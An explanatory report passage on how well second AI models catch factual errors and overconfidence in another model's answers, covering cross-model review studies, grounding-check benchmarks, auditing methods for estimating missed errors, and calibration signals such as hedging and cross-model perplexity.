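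Each model caught some errors that the other missed. Claude found 56 and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common. Together they found 56.7% of the errors, compared with the roughly 64% they would have found if their misses had been independent. The counts imply a correlation of about 0.31 between their misses. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the total only to 58%.

The results also varied a lot between runs. Claude's three fresh-context runs found 56, 37 and 29 errors. Depending on which runs were paired, mixed pairs found 45–57% of the errors and pairs of Claude reviews found 30–43%. The headline figures of 56.7% and 42.7% are at the top of those ranges, but every mixed pair found more errors than any pair of Claude reviews.

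### Which errors did the reviewers find?

Of the 150 planted errors, only 30 were factual and another 30 were internal contradictions. The other 90 concerned problems in real use, recoverability or missing content. All the reviewers did best on factual errors and internal contradictions, the two types that matter most for checking factual answers.

| Type of error | Claude, new session, no request | Gemini 2.5 Flash, with request | Gemini 2.5 Pro, with request | GPT-5.4, with request |
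|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual error | 48% | 35% | 48% | 58% |
| Internal contradiction | 37% | 33% | 38% | 53% |
| Problem in real use | 13% | 9% | 9% | 26% |
| Recoverability gap | 19% | 7% | 16% | 34% |
| Missing content | 19% | 17% | 14% | 21% |

GPT-5.4's ten-point lead on factual errors means it caught about three more in each full set of reviews. It still missed 42% of the factual errors. Its lead over the two Gemini models also shows how much the choice of outside reviewer matters.

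The best reviewer varied with the material. On code, Claude's F1 was 0.41, compared with 0.37 for GPT-5.4 with the request. On tutorials, Claude scored 0.25 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.42, and all six outside set-ups beat all four of Claude's. Song did not test these differences for significance, but the tutorial result was consistent across three outside models. It is also more relevant to a product that writes explanations.

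A small test on news gave similar results. It used 12 articles rated by the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact, whose analyses identified 43 errors. Over three reviews of each article, GPT-5.4 found 77% of the errors, Claude 56% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 51%. Claude and GPT-5.4 together found 86%, but they had six reviews per article, so that isn't a fair comparison with three. Precision was only 13–16%, which means roughly six out of every seven flags did not match any error PolitiFact had identified.

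An outside reviewer can also raise false alarms of its own. Song used keywords, without checking the results by hand, to classify 187 of the outside models' 1,995 false alarms (9.4%) as products of the reviewer's own training. In 136 of these, the reviewer said that a feature or tool mentioned by the generator did not exist, likely because the reviewer's knowledge was missing or outdated.

A reviewer trained before March 2026 could make the same mistake about ICAO's two-power-bank rule and reject a correct draft because it didn't know the rule. Giving it the current document should help, but adding a second reviewer with equally old training might not, because it could raise the same objection.

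### How far do Song's results carry?

The experiment had one author and used one generator's output, all of it in Korean. Its most serious weakness is how it counted errors. A program matched each reviewer's findings to the planted errors by line number, keywords and error type. A matching line number was enough for credit, even if the reviewer had described a different problem. If a reviewer flagged a real error that Claude had made by accident, the program counted it as a false alarm. Song did not check the matches by hand.

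The language of the reviews could also have distorted the main comparison. In the first run, Claude wrote 20 of its 30 fresh-context reviews in English, while most other reviews were in Korean. The program looked for keywords from Korean descriptions, so it may have missed some of Claude's correct findings. That would make GPT-5.4's contribution look larger than it was.

Using planted errors could have had the opposite effect. Claude had the correct text when it planted them, so few of them may come from its own false beliefs, which cause the errors that self-review is most likely to miss. Claude might do worse on natural mistakes than it did here, and a model with different knowledge might help more.

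Song made a partial check on natural mistakes using ReaLMistake, a public collection of older models' answers. GPT-4 and Llama-2-70B had each reviewed their own answers, and Claude 3 Opus had reviewed both sets. Among 649 answers with errors, a self-review plus a Claude review caught only 0.5 percentage points more than two self-reviews did, a difference that could be chance. The models date from early 2024 or before and only judged whether each answer contained an error, so this result is a weak guide to current reviewers, but it is a reason not to treat the 14-point gain as typical.

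### How could a test separate strength from difference?

GPT-5.4 differs from Claude in its developer, its training and perhaps its strength as a reviewer, and Song's results don't establish which of these differences produced GPT-5.4's lead. Microsoft's test of Critique has a similar limitation. To separate a reviewer's strength from the effect of using a different model, a test would need each model to review both its own work and the other's.

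The following invented miss rates for models A and B show why:

| Reviewer | A's errors (B is stronger) | B's errors (B is stronger) | A's errors (equally strong) | B's errors (equally strong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 50% | 60% | 40% |
| B | 40% | 30% | 40% | 60% |

Model B might miss 40% of model A's errors while A misses 60% of them when reviewing its own work. If B is stronger, it also catches more of B's errors than A does, and the average miss rate might be 45% whether the models review their own work or each other's. If the models are equally strong but each tends to miss the kinds of errors it makes, the average is 60% for self-review and 40% for cross-review. An experiment in which only A writes the drafts can't distinguish these cases.

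A fuller test would use a strong and a weak model from each of at least two developers. Every model would write answers, then review all the answers, including its own, in a new session, with the same prompt and without being told which model wrote them. People would label the naturally occurring errors. The analysis could then separate the effects of the reviewer's general strictness, how hard each model's errors are to catch, a shared developer and self-review.

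Jin and colleagues' matrix already covers most of this for medical images, though it doesn't include a separate effect for models from the same family. A test on factual text should also compare two reviews by the model that wrote the draft, two by the outside model, and one by each. If the mixed pair did best regardless of which model wrote the draft, that would be good evidence that using different models helps beyond the strength of either one.

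## How many errors get past the reviewer, and how can an operator find out?

An operator needs to know how often the reviewer misses errors in the drafts it will receive. Public tests give only a rough idea, because their makers choose the documents, the errors and the share of bad answers, all of which affect the result. To measure the miss rate for its own product, the operator has to look for errors among the answers that the reviewer passed.

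### OpenAI's test against company filings

OpenAI tested the grounding check it offers developers using 300 statements and 15 annual and quarterly reports from Microsoft, Oracle and Ford. Half of the statements clearly conflict with the reports or have no support in them. The other half match the reports or contain nothing to check.

The check gives each statement a confidence score and flags it if the score passes a threshold that the developer sets. OpenAI reports each model's precision when the check catches 80%, 90% or 95% of the bad statements:

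| Model | Precision at 80% recall | At 90% recall | At 95% recall | Implied false-alarm rate at 95% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini (default) | 80.6% | 78.9% | 78.9% | 25% |
| gpt-4.1 | 78.5% | 78.5% | 78.5% | 26% |
| gpt-5-mini | 81.3% | 81.3% | 77.0% | 28% |
| gpt-5 | 73.2% | 68.6% | 67.0% | 47% |

The last column follows from the one before it. When half of the statements are bad, a recall of r and a precision of p imply:

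false-alarm rate = r(1−p)/p

At 95% recall, the default model would wrongly flag about 25% of sound statements (0.95 × 0.211 / 0.789), up from roughly 19% at 80% recall. On this test, it could therefore cut its misses from 20% to 5% with about six more false alarms per hundred sound statements. Gpt-5 would have to flag almost half of the sound statements to reach the same recall.

With only 150 sound statements, a measured false-alarm rate of 25% is consistent with a true rate of about 18% to 32%. Some precision figures repeat across columns, probably because the confidence scores cluster around a few values. If so, a developer would have only a few recall levels to choose from. OpenAI recommends a starting threshold of 0.7, but the table doesn't show what recall that produces.

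OpenAI then repeated the test with smaller and larger collections of documents. The table gives precision at 95% recall:

| Size of collection | gpt-4.1-mini | gpt-4.1 | gpt-5-mini | gpt-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MB | 85.1% | 83.9% | 82.1% | 64.5% |
| 3 MB (main test) | 78.9% | 78.5% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| 11 MB | 75.7% | 75.3% | 81.7% | 63.3% |
| 105 MB | 72.2% | 74.3% | 71.1% | 68.3% |

For the default model, the decline from 85.1% to 72.2% means that the false-alarm rate more than doubles, from 17% to 37%. OpenAI says this happens because a search of a large collection returns passages that resemble the statement but don't settle it. For example, if an operator added every airline's baggage page to the power bank checker's documents, the checker might compare a correct US limit with a foreign carrier's stricter one. gpt-5 is an exception because its precision was highest with the largest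 collection, although OpenAI's summary describes its performance as dropping at larger scales.

### Errors that models make unprompted

The bad statements in OpenAI's test are clear-cut by design. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, tested grounding checks on errors that models had made without being asked to. They used the question-answering part of RAGTruth and a new set of their own, TRIVIA+, which has 3,224 answers and much longer source texts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted as a judge, did as follows:

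| Test set | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth, questions only | 14% | 20% | 48% |
| TRIVIA+ | 18% | 29% | 60% |

The false-alarm rates, calculated from the reported precision, recall and accuracy, are similar to the 25% for OpenAI's default model, but the miss rates are about three times as high. The models and documents differ too, so the type of error may not explain the whole gap. The judge also did worse on long sources. Its F1 on TRIVIA+ was 0.71 when the source had fewer than 1,000 characters and 0.62 when it had more than 5,000.

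Newer models still have this problem. *SIRIN* (2026), a paper on a set of detection tools, reports an F1 of 60% for GPT-5.4-mini on RAGTruth's questions, about the same as the older Claude model's 62%. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, reached 71% after extra training for the task.

A checker that catches most errors can still send many sound claims for repair. In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), the claim checker caught 86% of unsupported claims, but only 40% of its flags were right. An earlier step that chose which answers to repair had left out 203 answers in which people had marked a hallucination. Later steps could not fix them, so the 86% overstates what the whole system would catch.

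### Checks without a supplied document

Open-domain checkers also have to find the evidence, and their published results range from excellent to poor, depending on the claims. The checker in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) correctly judged 95.2% of the claims in FEVER, which are checked against Wikipedia, and 87.3% of the scientific claims in SciFact-Open. In both tests it searched a fixed collection, which is easier than searching the open web. Accuracy combines misses and false alarms, so the miss rate can't be calculated from either figure.

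News articles were harder to check. In Song's small PolitiFact test, the three reviewers missed between 23% and 49% of the errors, even with three attempts at each article.

Long research reports are hard to check, even for specialists. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level researchers to check claims in AI-written reports on their own subjects. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers, and four in five of those contained a planted fault. The researchers judged only 60.8% of the hidden tests correctly. That score means they misjudged between about 24% and 49% of the planted faults, depending on how many of the sound claims in the test they got right.

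Huang and colleagues built a checker that reads whole documents and asks follow-up questions about them. It beat an older checker by 27.5 percentage points on their own benchmark. But if specialists can be wrong this often, a checker's score on such reports depends heavily on who wrote the answer key.

### What faulty labels do to a score

Grounding tests have the same problem. Seo and colleagues found that 117 of 1,749 statements (6.7%) had the wrong label, in addition to the 9% they judged ambiguous. Correcting the wrong labels and removing the ambiguous statements raised the score of OpenAI's o1 from 73 to 85 and that of MiniCheck, the small trained checker, from 73 to 81. MiniCheck still fell from second to fifth among the nine models ranked.

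These percentages don't apply to the original test sets, because Seo and colleagues had already filtered the statements and balanced the labels. People also inspected only 344 of the statements, all with labels that at least one model had disagreed with. If every model repeated a labeller's mistake, the mistake would have stayed in the data.

Wrong labels in the test set can make a checker seem to miss more errors than it does. Suppose a checker catches 95% of errors and flags 10% of sound statements. If 7% of the statements labelled "bad" are actually sound, the checker will correctly pass most of those, but each pass will count as a miss. Its measured miss rate will be about 11% instead of 5%.

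Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, found more signs of this in two sets of news summaries. Two people reviewed cases where GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with each other but not with the label, and sided with the models in 15 of 21 cases from one set and 55 of 63 from the other. Both people could read the models' reasons, though, so a persuasive argument for a wrong verdict might have swayed them.

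### Why a balanced test flatters a checker

Half of the statements in OpenAI's test are bad. Errors are rarer in live traffic, so the reviewer's precision would be lower there. If 5% of 1,000 live statements were bad, the default model, with the same 95% recall and 25% false-alarm rate, would catch about 48 of the 50 bad statements and miss two or three. It would also flag about 240 sound statements, so only about one flag in six would be right.

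The table shows how this changes with the share of bad statements:

| Bad statements per 1,000 | Caught | Missed | Sound statements flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 475 | 25 | 127 | 79% |
| 130 | 124 | 6–7 | 221 | 36% |
| 50 | 47–48 | 2–3 | 241 | 16% |
| 10 | 9–10 | 0–1 | 252 | 4% |

The middle rows are realistic for general chat, at least for 2025 models. On prompts typical of ChatGPT use, OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* shows error rates from 4.5% of claims for gpt-5-thinking to 12.9% for GPT-4o. The share of responses with at least one major error ranged from 4.8% to 22%.

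Newer generators probably make fewer errors. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on three sets of difficult prompts, although OpenAI warns that error rates on those prompts don't represent ordinary use. As the generator improves, a larger share of the reviewer's flags will be false, even if the reviewer gets no worse.

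The share of bad answers also distorts F1, which many papers use to compare checkers. In *SIRIN*, GPT-5.4-mini's F1 was 60% on RAGTruth's questions and 86% on its data-to-text tasks, in which a model turns records into prose. But it told bad answers from sound ones about equally well on both, with an AUROC of 89% on the questions and 87% on the data-to-text tasks. AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a random bad answer a higher suspicion score than a random sound one.

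Another detector, based on the language model DeBERTa, had an AUROC of 49% on the data-to-text tasks, no better than chance, but its F1 was 78%. A detector that flagged every answer would get the same F1 if 64% of the answers were bad.

### Auditing the answers that passed

Operators can't learn the miss rate by reading only the flagged answers, because those would look the same whether the reviewer missed few bad answers or many. Suppose a reviewer flags 10,000 of 100,000 answers, and people check a sample of the flagged ones and find that 30% are bad. The reviewer has then caught about 3,000 bad answers. If 0.1% of the other 90,000 are bad, it has missed 90, or about 3% of all the bad answers. If 5% are bad, it has missed 4,500, or 60%.

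The operator therefore needs people to read a random sample of the passed answers as well. If 2% of those turn out to be bad, the calculation is:

- Caught: 10,000 × 30% = 3,000
- Missed: 90,000 × 2% = 1,800
- Miss rate: 1,800 / (3,000 + 1,800) = 37.5%

The reviewer misses more than a third of errors, even though only one delivered answer in 50 is bad.

The precision of this estimate depends mostly on how many bad answers people find among the passed ones. Let a and b be the shares of flagged and passed answers that are bad, and let k₁ and k₂ be the numbers of bad answers found in the two samples. The standard error of the logarithm of missed/caught is approximately:

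√((1−a)/k₁ + (1−b)/k₂)

Suppose people read 500 flagged answers and find 150 bad ones. The 95% interval for the miss rate then depends on how many passed answers they read:

| Passed answers read | Bad ones found | Estimated miss rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4 | 37.5% | 18–62% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 37.5% | 28–49% |
| 5,000 | 100 | 37.5% | 32–43% |

In this example, the best use of a fixed amount of reading is to check between four and five passed answers for every flagged one. Finding no errors in a small sample doesn't show that the miss rate is low. If people read 300 passed answers and found nothing wrong, up to about 1% of passed answers could still be bad, which would mean 900 missed errors and a miss rate of 23%.

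If the reviewer gives confidence scores, the operator can sample more heavily from answers that only just passed, and weight the results to correct for the oversampling. The operator also has to sample answers that passed easily, because a reviewer that makes the same errors as the generator may give wrong answers high scores.

The people who read the answers make mistakes too. After two rounds of training, individual annotators in Chen and colleagues' project were right about 77% of the time, and pairs who agreed were right 89% of the time. The work is also slow. Seo and colleagues' annotators took about four minutes per difficult case, and at that speed one person would need 100 hours to read 1,500 answers.

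Mixing the flagged and passed answers and hiding the reviewer's verdicts helps auditors estimate the miss rate accurately. Suppose auditors can read the reviewer's objections, and so recognise every bad answer among the flagged ones but overlook half of those among the passed ones. They would find the equivalent of 3,000 caught errors and 900 missed ones, and report a miss rate of 23%. If they couldn't see the verdicts and overlooked half of the bad answers in both groups, they would find 1,500 and 900, and report the correct rate of 37.5%.

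Auditors may also wrongly mark sound answers as bad. Because so few passed answers are bad, doing this to just 1% of sound answers would raise the estimated miss rate from 37.5% to about 47%. A second person should therefore confirm each error found among the passed answers, which takes little time because there are few to check.

### Estimating the total from two reviewers

An operator can estimate the number of missed errors with less work by measuring how much two reviewers' findings overlap. Biologists estimate animal populations in the same way. They catch some animals, mark and release them, then catch a second batch and count how many have marks. If half of the second batch is marked, the first catch was probably about half of the population.

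Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, trace the method to Petersen, who used it in 1896 to estimate how many fish were migrating into the Limfjord in Denmark. They point out that it can apply to any search by two or more people. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) discusses its use with two inspectors who each overlook some defects.

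If the reviewers find n₁ and n₂ errors, with n₁₂ in common, the estimate is:

total errors = n₁ × n₂ / n₁₂

Song planted 150 errors, so the estimate can be checked against the true total. Claude found 56 and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common, which gives an estimated total of 56 × 64 / 35, or about 102. The two reviews together found 85 errors, so the estimate implies that both models missed about 17, when they actually both missed 65.

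The shortfall is too large to be due to chance. *From Blackbirds to Black Holes* (2017), a paper on using the method in astronomy, describes a version adjusted for small numbers, which also gives an estimate of 102. The usual 95% interval around that estimate is about 88 to 115, so an operator would have been confident in a wrong estimate.

The estimate is too low because it treats the two searches as independent. *Estimation of population size based on capture recapture designs* (2021) defines independence to mean that capture in one search does not change the chance of capture in the other. But Claude found 55% of the errors that GPT-5.4 had found and only 24% of those it had missed. The formula applies the 55% to all the errors, but Claude found only 37% of them. Independent reviews would have had about 24 errors in common. These had 35, which reduces the estimate to 24/35 of the true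 total.

As with the multiple-choice tests, differences in difficulty alone can produce this pattern. Suppose there are 50 easy errors and 100 hard ones, and two unrelated reviewers each find 90% of the easy errors and 10% of the hard ones. Each finds 55 on average, with about 41 or 42 in common, and the formula gives a total of 73 instead of 150. The estimate is too low because both reviewers find mostly the easy errors, and the formula gives a smaller total when more of their findings overlap.

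Using the same model twice makes the problem worse. Two of Claude's reviews, each done in a new session, found 37 and 29 errors. They had 21 errors in common, which gives an estimated total of 51.

When reviewers tend to find the same errors, the estimate is best treated as a rough minimum. It can be too high if the reviewers specialise, for example with one checking figures and the other citations, because they will rarely find the same error. In a live product, people would first have to remove false alarms and decide which flags refer to the same error, so the shortcut saves less work than it seems to.

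### Planted errors

An operator can plant known errors in sound answers, run the answers through the reviewer in a test system that no user sees, and count how many errors it catches. Because the operator knows the total number of planted errors, they can calculate the share the reviewer misses. That share is a useful estimate of the miss rate only if the planted errors are as hard to find as natural ones.

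Errors that a model writes on request are sometimes much easier to detect than other errors. Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to detect errors, and it reached an F1 of 0.996 on HaluEval, a test set in which GPT-3.5 had written wrong answers on request. Its F1 was 0.67 on RAGTruth and 0.66 on TRIVIA+. HaluEval's wrong answers were so unlike the correct ones that the model could probably recognise them by style.

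The gap between detection rates for artificial and natural errors varies from one checker to another. When Biswas and Vernier gave GPT-4o another company's prompt, it caught 84% of the errors in HaluBench, which a model had created by altering correct answers, and 68% of the natural errors in RAGTruth. With their own prompt, it caught 82% and 83%.

An operator who uses the wrong recall figure can badly misjudge how many errors got through. If a reviewer has caught 3,000 natural errors and the operator assumes 84% recall, it will estimate that 571 got through. At 68% recall, the estimate is 1,412.

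Planted errors can be made more realistic by copying real ones. Huang and colleagues studied how research tools fail, then altered sentences in the same ways, for example by citing the wrong source, reversing cause and effect or dropping a qualification. They used these errors to test the people doing the checking, and an audit can usefully do the same. A fixed set of planted errors can also show whether a reviewer's performance has changed. If the reviewer caught 90% of the set last month and catches 70% today, something has probably gone wrong, even if neither figure matches the share of real errors it catches.

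### Can another model do the audit?

An operator could afford to check every passed answer by using a model instead of human auditors. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a model with web access that graded the claims in responses to typical ChatGPT prompts. People who checked the same claims agreed with it 75% of the time. OpenAI examined the disagreements and found that the model tended to identify more real errors than the people had.

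That is a good reason to use a model to look for errors, but a weaker one for trusting the rate it reports. When errors are rare, even a few false alarms make a large difference. Let e be the true error rate, r the judge's recall and f its false-alarm rate:

measured error rate = e·r + (1−e)·f

A judge with 80% recall and a 2% false-alarm rate would give an error rate of 4.5% when the true rate was 3.2%. An operator can calculate the true rate from the judge's figure, but needs human labels to measure the judge's recall and false-alarm rate. Those labels should come from answers that the reviewer passed, because the judge's recall may be much lower on errors that the reviewer missed.

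A judge's labels can also inflate the score of a checker that makes similar mistakes. Chen and colleagues had a leading commercial model label the TRIVIA+ answers, and its labels matched the human ones about 75% of the time. One prompted checker had an F1 of 0.93 against the model's labels, whose mistakes resembled its own, but only 0.69 against the human labels. Random mistakes had the opposite effect. When Chen and colleagues reversed 15% of the human labels at random, the same checker's F1 fell to 0.61.

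*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* reports low agreement between its automatic judges, which also differed substantially on how much the repairs had helped.

A second judge may remove false alarms without finding any of the errors that the first judge missed. *MAM-AI* (2026) describes a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. Its developers rejected one judge, gpt-oss-120b, because it counted refusals and omissions as hallucinations. They then had a specialised detector, Lynx-70B, check all 2,989 answers in their test, and GPT-5 re-read each answer that Lynx flagged. The second check was necessary because only 36–57% of Lynx's flags were right.

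But GPT-5 did not check the answers that Lynx passed, so the final count left out any error that Lynx missed. The evidence on correlated errors does not fully support the paper's argument that the audit shares no blind spot with the assistant because the models come from different families.

The most promising results come from combining models with people. In Huang and colleagues' study, the specialists' accuracy on the hidden tests rose from 60.8% to 90.9% after four rounds in which they judged evidence from models that disputed the existing labels. Some of that gain may have come from the specialists looking at the claims again.

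In the audit above, a judge model could mark each of the 90,000 passed answers as suspicious or unsuspicious, and people could read a random sample of each group. Suppose it marks 5,000 as suspicious and people find that 20% of those are bad, which makes 1,000 missed errors. If people sampled only the suspicious group, they would report a miss rate of 25%. They would not detect the other 800 missed errors, which are among the 85,000 answers that neither model questioned, at a rate of less than one in a hundred.

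## Can a second model tell when an answer is too confident?

A second model can estimate how likely an answer is to be right, and in some tests it does this better than the model that wrote the answer. Checking for overconfidence is harder, because the second model also has to judge how sure the answer sounds. The evidence comes from benchmarks, mostly with short answers and small models.

A reviewer needs to check whether an answer's confidence is justified as well as whether the answer is true. Suppose the assistant tells 100 travellers "Your airline will let you bring it", and 85 of the airlines do. A reviewer that knew every airline's rules but checked only for truth would object to 15 of the answers and pass the other 85, even though the assistant had no grounds for certainty in any of them. "Most airlines allow it, but check with yours" would have suited every traveller. An answer can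 also be too weak, as when the assistant expresses a firm rule as "You might want to keep it in your cabin bag".

### Calibration and its limits

A model is calibrated if answers it gives with 90% confidence prove right 90% of the time. No single answer can show this, so evaluators group many answers by stated confidence and compare each group's confidence with its accuracy. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of the groups:

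ECE = sum over groups of (group's share of all answers) × |accuracy − stated confidence|

Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions, and readers take its wording to express these levels of confidence:

| Wording | Confidence readers infer | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The limit is..." | 95% | 60 | 48 | 80% | 15 points |
| "The limit is probably..." | 75% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 5 points |
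| "The limit might be..." | 40% | 10 | 5 | 50% | 10 points |

The ECE is 0.6 × 15 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.1 × 10 = 11.5 points. The flat statements are overconfident and the "might be" answers are too cautious, but ECE counts both gaps the same way, so an operator worried about overconfidence should look at each group's gap as well as the average.

Stated confidence can have a low ECE without helping readers decide which answers to doubt. This assistant is right 74 times in 100, so it could reach an ECE of zero by adding "I'm 74% sure" to every answer. Those statements would lack what *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) calls *discrimination*, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. AUROC measures discrimination, and guessing scores 50%.

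A product that withholds doubtful answers will also withhold many correct ones if it can't reliably tell right answers from wrong ones. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that was wrong 25% of the time and whose confidence had an AUROC of 71%. To cut its error rate to 5%, it had to withhold 52% of its correct answers. With an AUROC of 85%, the top of the range they found in research on realistic factual questions, it would still have to withhold about 28% of them. Softening the wording of doubtful answers avoids this loss, because the user still gets the answer.

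### Why do models sound sure when they are guessing?

OpenAI argues in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the usual tests reward guessing. A model that guesses a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring a point, while answering "I don't know" always scores zero. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was right 24% of the time and wrong 75%, and almost never declined to answer. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini was right 22% of the time and wrong 26%, and declined to answer the rest. A leaderboard based on accuracy would rank o4-mini higher, although it made nearly three times as many errors.

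OpenAI's remedy is to penalise confident errors more than uncertainty, and to give partial credit for expressing doubt. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong one costs k points and declining earns nothing. A guess with probability p of being right then pays off on average only if:

p > k / (1 + k)

With a penalty of k = 3, a model gains from answering only when it is more than 75% sure, while with no penalty every guess is worth making.

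The SimpleQA comparison doesn't prove that grading causes overconfidence, because the two models differ in other ways. Yona and colleagues suspect that models can't fully distinguish their errors from their knowledge. If so, better incentives would make them withhold good answers along with bad ones. The newer model's accuracy was only two points lower, but this is weak evidence against their suspicion, because most guesses on the test are wrong and a model that declines to guess loses few correct answers.

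Reviewers can also favour a confident tone. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), language models rated confident and hedged versions of job interviews with the same technical content. Llama 70B credited 7 of 11 confident interviews with at least a basic understanding, but only 2 of 11 hedged ones. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) cites similar research by Lee and colleagues, in which judges marked down expressions of uncertainty. A reviewer asked for one overall quality score might therefore prefer the overconfident draft, so asking about tone and correctness separately is safer.

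### What can the reviewer measure?

Four signals are available, and they require different kinds of access:

| Signal | What it measures | What the check needs |
|---|---|---|
| Hedging words | How sure the answer sounds | The draft |
| The generator's token probabilities | How strongly the generator favoured the words it chose | Access to those probabilities |
| Agreement among repeated answers | How consistently the generator gives the same answer | Several more answers to the question |
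| The second model's surprise | How unlikely the second model finds the draft's words | Access to the second model's probabilities |

A check for overconfidence needs both hedging words, which show how confident the answer sounds, and the other signals, which help estimate whether it is right.

Hedging words by themselves are a poor guide to accuracy. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 142 factual questions, each asked both in full and with a key detail missing. About 75% of the wrong answers contained no hedge, and hedging separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 56%, where 50% is chance.

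Removing the detail, such as the name of the chief in a question about his tribe, raised the error rate among attempted answers from 39% to 52%. But the models hedged 27% of their wrong answers when the detail was missing and 22% when it was included, a difference that could be due to chance. *MRI-Eval* (2026), a test of knowledge about MRI scanners, found no relationship between hedging and error in 5,460 answers from four models.

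The same hedging phrase can also reflect different levels of confidence in different tasks. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They estimated a model's confidence in a sentence by sampling more answers and counting how many contradicted it, then averaged the results for each hedging phrase. For GPT-5, that average was off by 11 points on new questions from the same dataset and by 26 points on questions from other datasets. A reviewer therefore can't rely on a fixed table that converts a generator's "probably" into a percentage.

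Asking the generator to state its confidence as a number may not help either. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes earlier research in which models reported an average confidence of 94%, regardless of how good their explanations were.

Token probabilities are the probabilities a model assigns to every possible next token at each step as it writes. Their *entropy* is high when the model spreads them over many options. High entropy suggests uncertainty, but a generator that has firmly learned the wrong limit will still write "200 watt-hours" with low entropy. Some services also withhold the probabilities, including the one Sadi and colleagues used.

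### Does a repeated answer deserve more trust?

Agreement among repeated answers has the same weakness, because a model can repeat a mistake as consistently as a correct answer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) audited this signal with 265,000 answers collected by 53 participants in a graduate computer science course. They asked models in the GPT-4.1 family each question 50 times, using questions from GPQA Diamond and the AIME mathematics competition. Ding measured agreement as the share of the 50 answers that matched the most common one.

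In every set-up, answers with more agreement were more likely to be right, but the rank correlations were only 0.20 to 0.59. The full GPT-4.1 model reached at least 80% agreement in 77% of GPQA cases. Its most common answer was wrong in 48% of those cases and 52% of all GPQA cases, so high agreement barely improved the odds of being right. Using agreement as a confidence score would have given an expected calibration error (ECE) of 41 points.

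GPT-4.1 mini did better when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. Its ECE fell to 22 points, and 28% of its high-agreement answers were wrong. Part of the agreement came from the multiple-choice format. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1 mini's most common answer had the same content across orders on only 35% of them.

The main audit didn't cover models trained to reason, and some GPQA questions appear to have faulty answer keys. Still, the result is a reason not to treat 45 matching answers out of 50 as 90% confidence. Agreement was more useful for saving computation. In a simulation, stopping as soon as the answers converged used 60% fewer samples without raising the error rate.

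### How surprised is the second model?

A second model can provide a signal that doesn't depend on the generator's own confidence. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, have a verifier read the question and the draft without writing anything. They record the probability p it assigns to each of the draft's T tokens, given the question and the tokens before it. *Cross-model perplexity* combines those probabilities into a measure of surprise:

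perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × sum of log p over the draft's tokens)

For a single token, perplexity is 1/p, where p is the probability the verifier gives that token. If the verifier gives "160" (the correct limit) a 90% chance and "200" (the wrong one) a 2% chance, the perplexity is about 1.1 for "160" and 50 for "200".

*Cross-model entropy* measures how widely the verifier spreads its probabilities at each position, regardless of which token the draft contains. If the verifier puts most of its probability on "160", entropy is low even when the draft gives 200, and only perplexity would reveal the conflict. Entropy is high when the verifier spreads its probability across many possible limits, even if the draft is right.

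Gorbett and Jana compared both scores with the generator's own entropy on pairs of models. The table gives the average AUROC for detecting wrong answers:

| Test | Generator's entropy | Cross-model perplexity | Cross-model entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 59.5% | 72.7% | 62.5% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 58.4% | 62.3% | 62.1% |
| TriviaQA, with a passage to read | 73.2% | 65.6% | 74.3% |
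| TriviaQA, from memory | 77.9% | 75.0% | 73.8% |

The second model helped most on multiple-choice questions. On trivia answered from memory, which was the test closest to an open-domain check, the generator's own entropy did slightly better than either cross-model score.

Results depended heavily on the choice of verifier. When Qwen-7B checked OLMo-7B on MMLU, perplexity scored 90%, while the generator's entropy did no better than guessing. When it checked Mistral-7B on TriviaQA passages, perplexity scored 42%, worse than guessing, while the generator's entropy scored 85%. Gorbett and Jana attribute such failures to a verifier that shares the generator's gaps in knowledge or is no more accurate than the generator. On MMLU, a similar-sized model from another family could work as well as a much stronger one, but on TriviaQA stronger verifiers did better.

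Having the verifier write its own answer and comparing it with the draft worked better still. This reached an AUROC of 90% on GSM8K, although the gain over the better cross-model score was three points or less on the other tests. It also takes more computation, because the verifier has to generate text. Asking the verifier directly whether the draft was right, and measuring the probability of "yes", scored only 51–53% on every test except GSM8K. A current leading model would probably do better at this, since none of the verifiers had more than 8 billion parameters.

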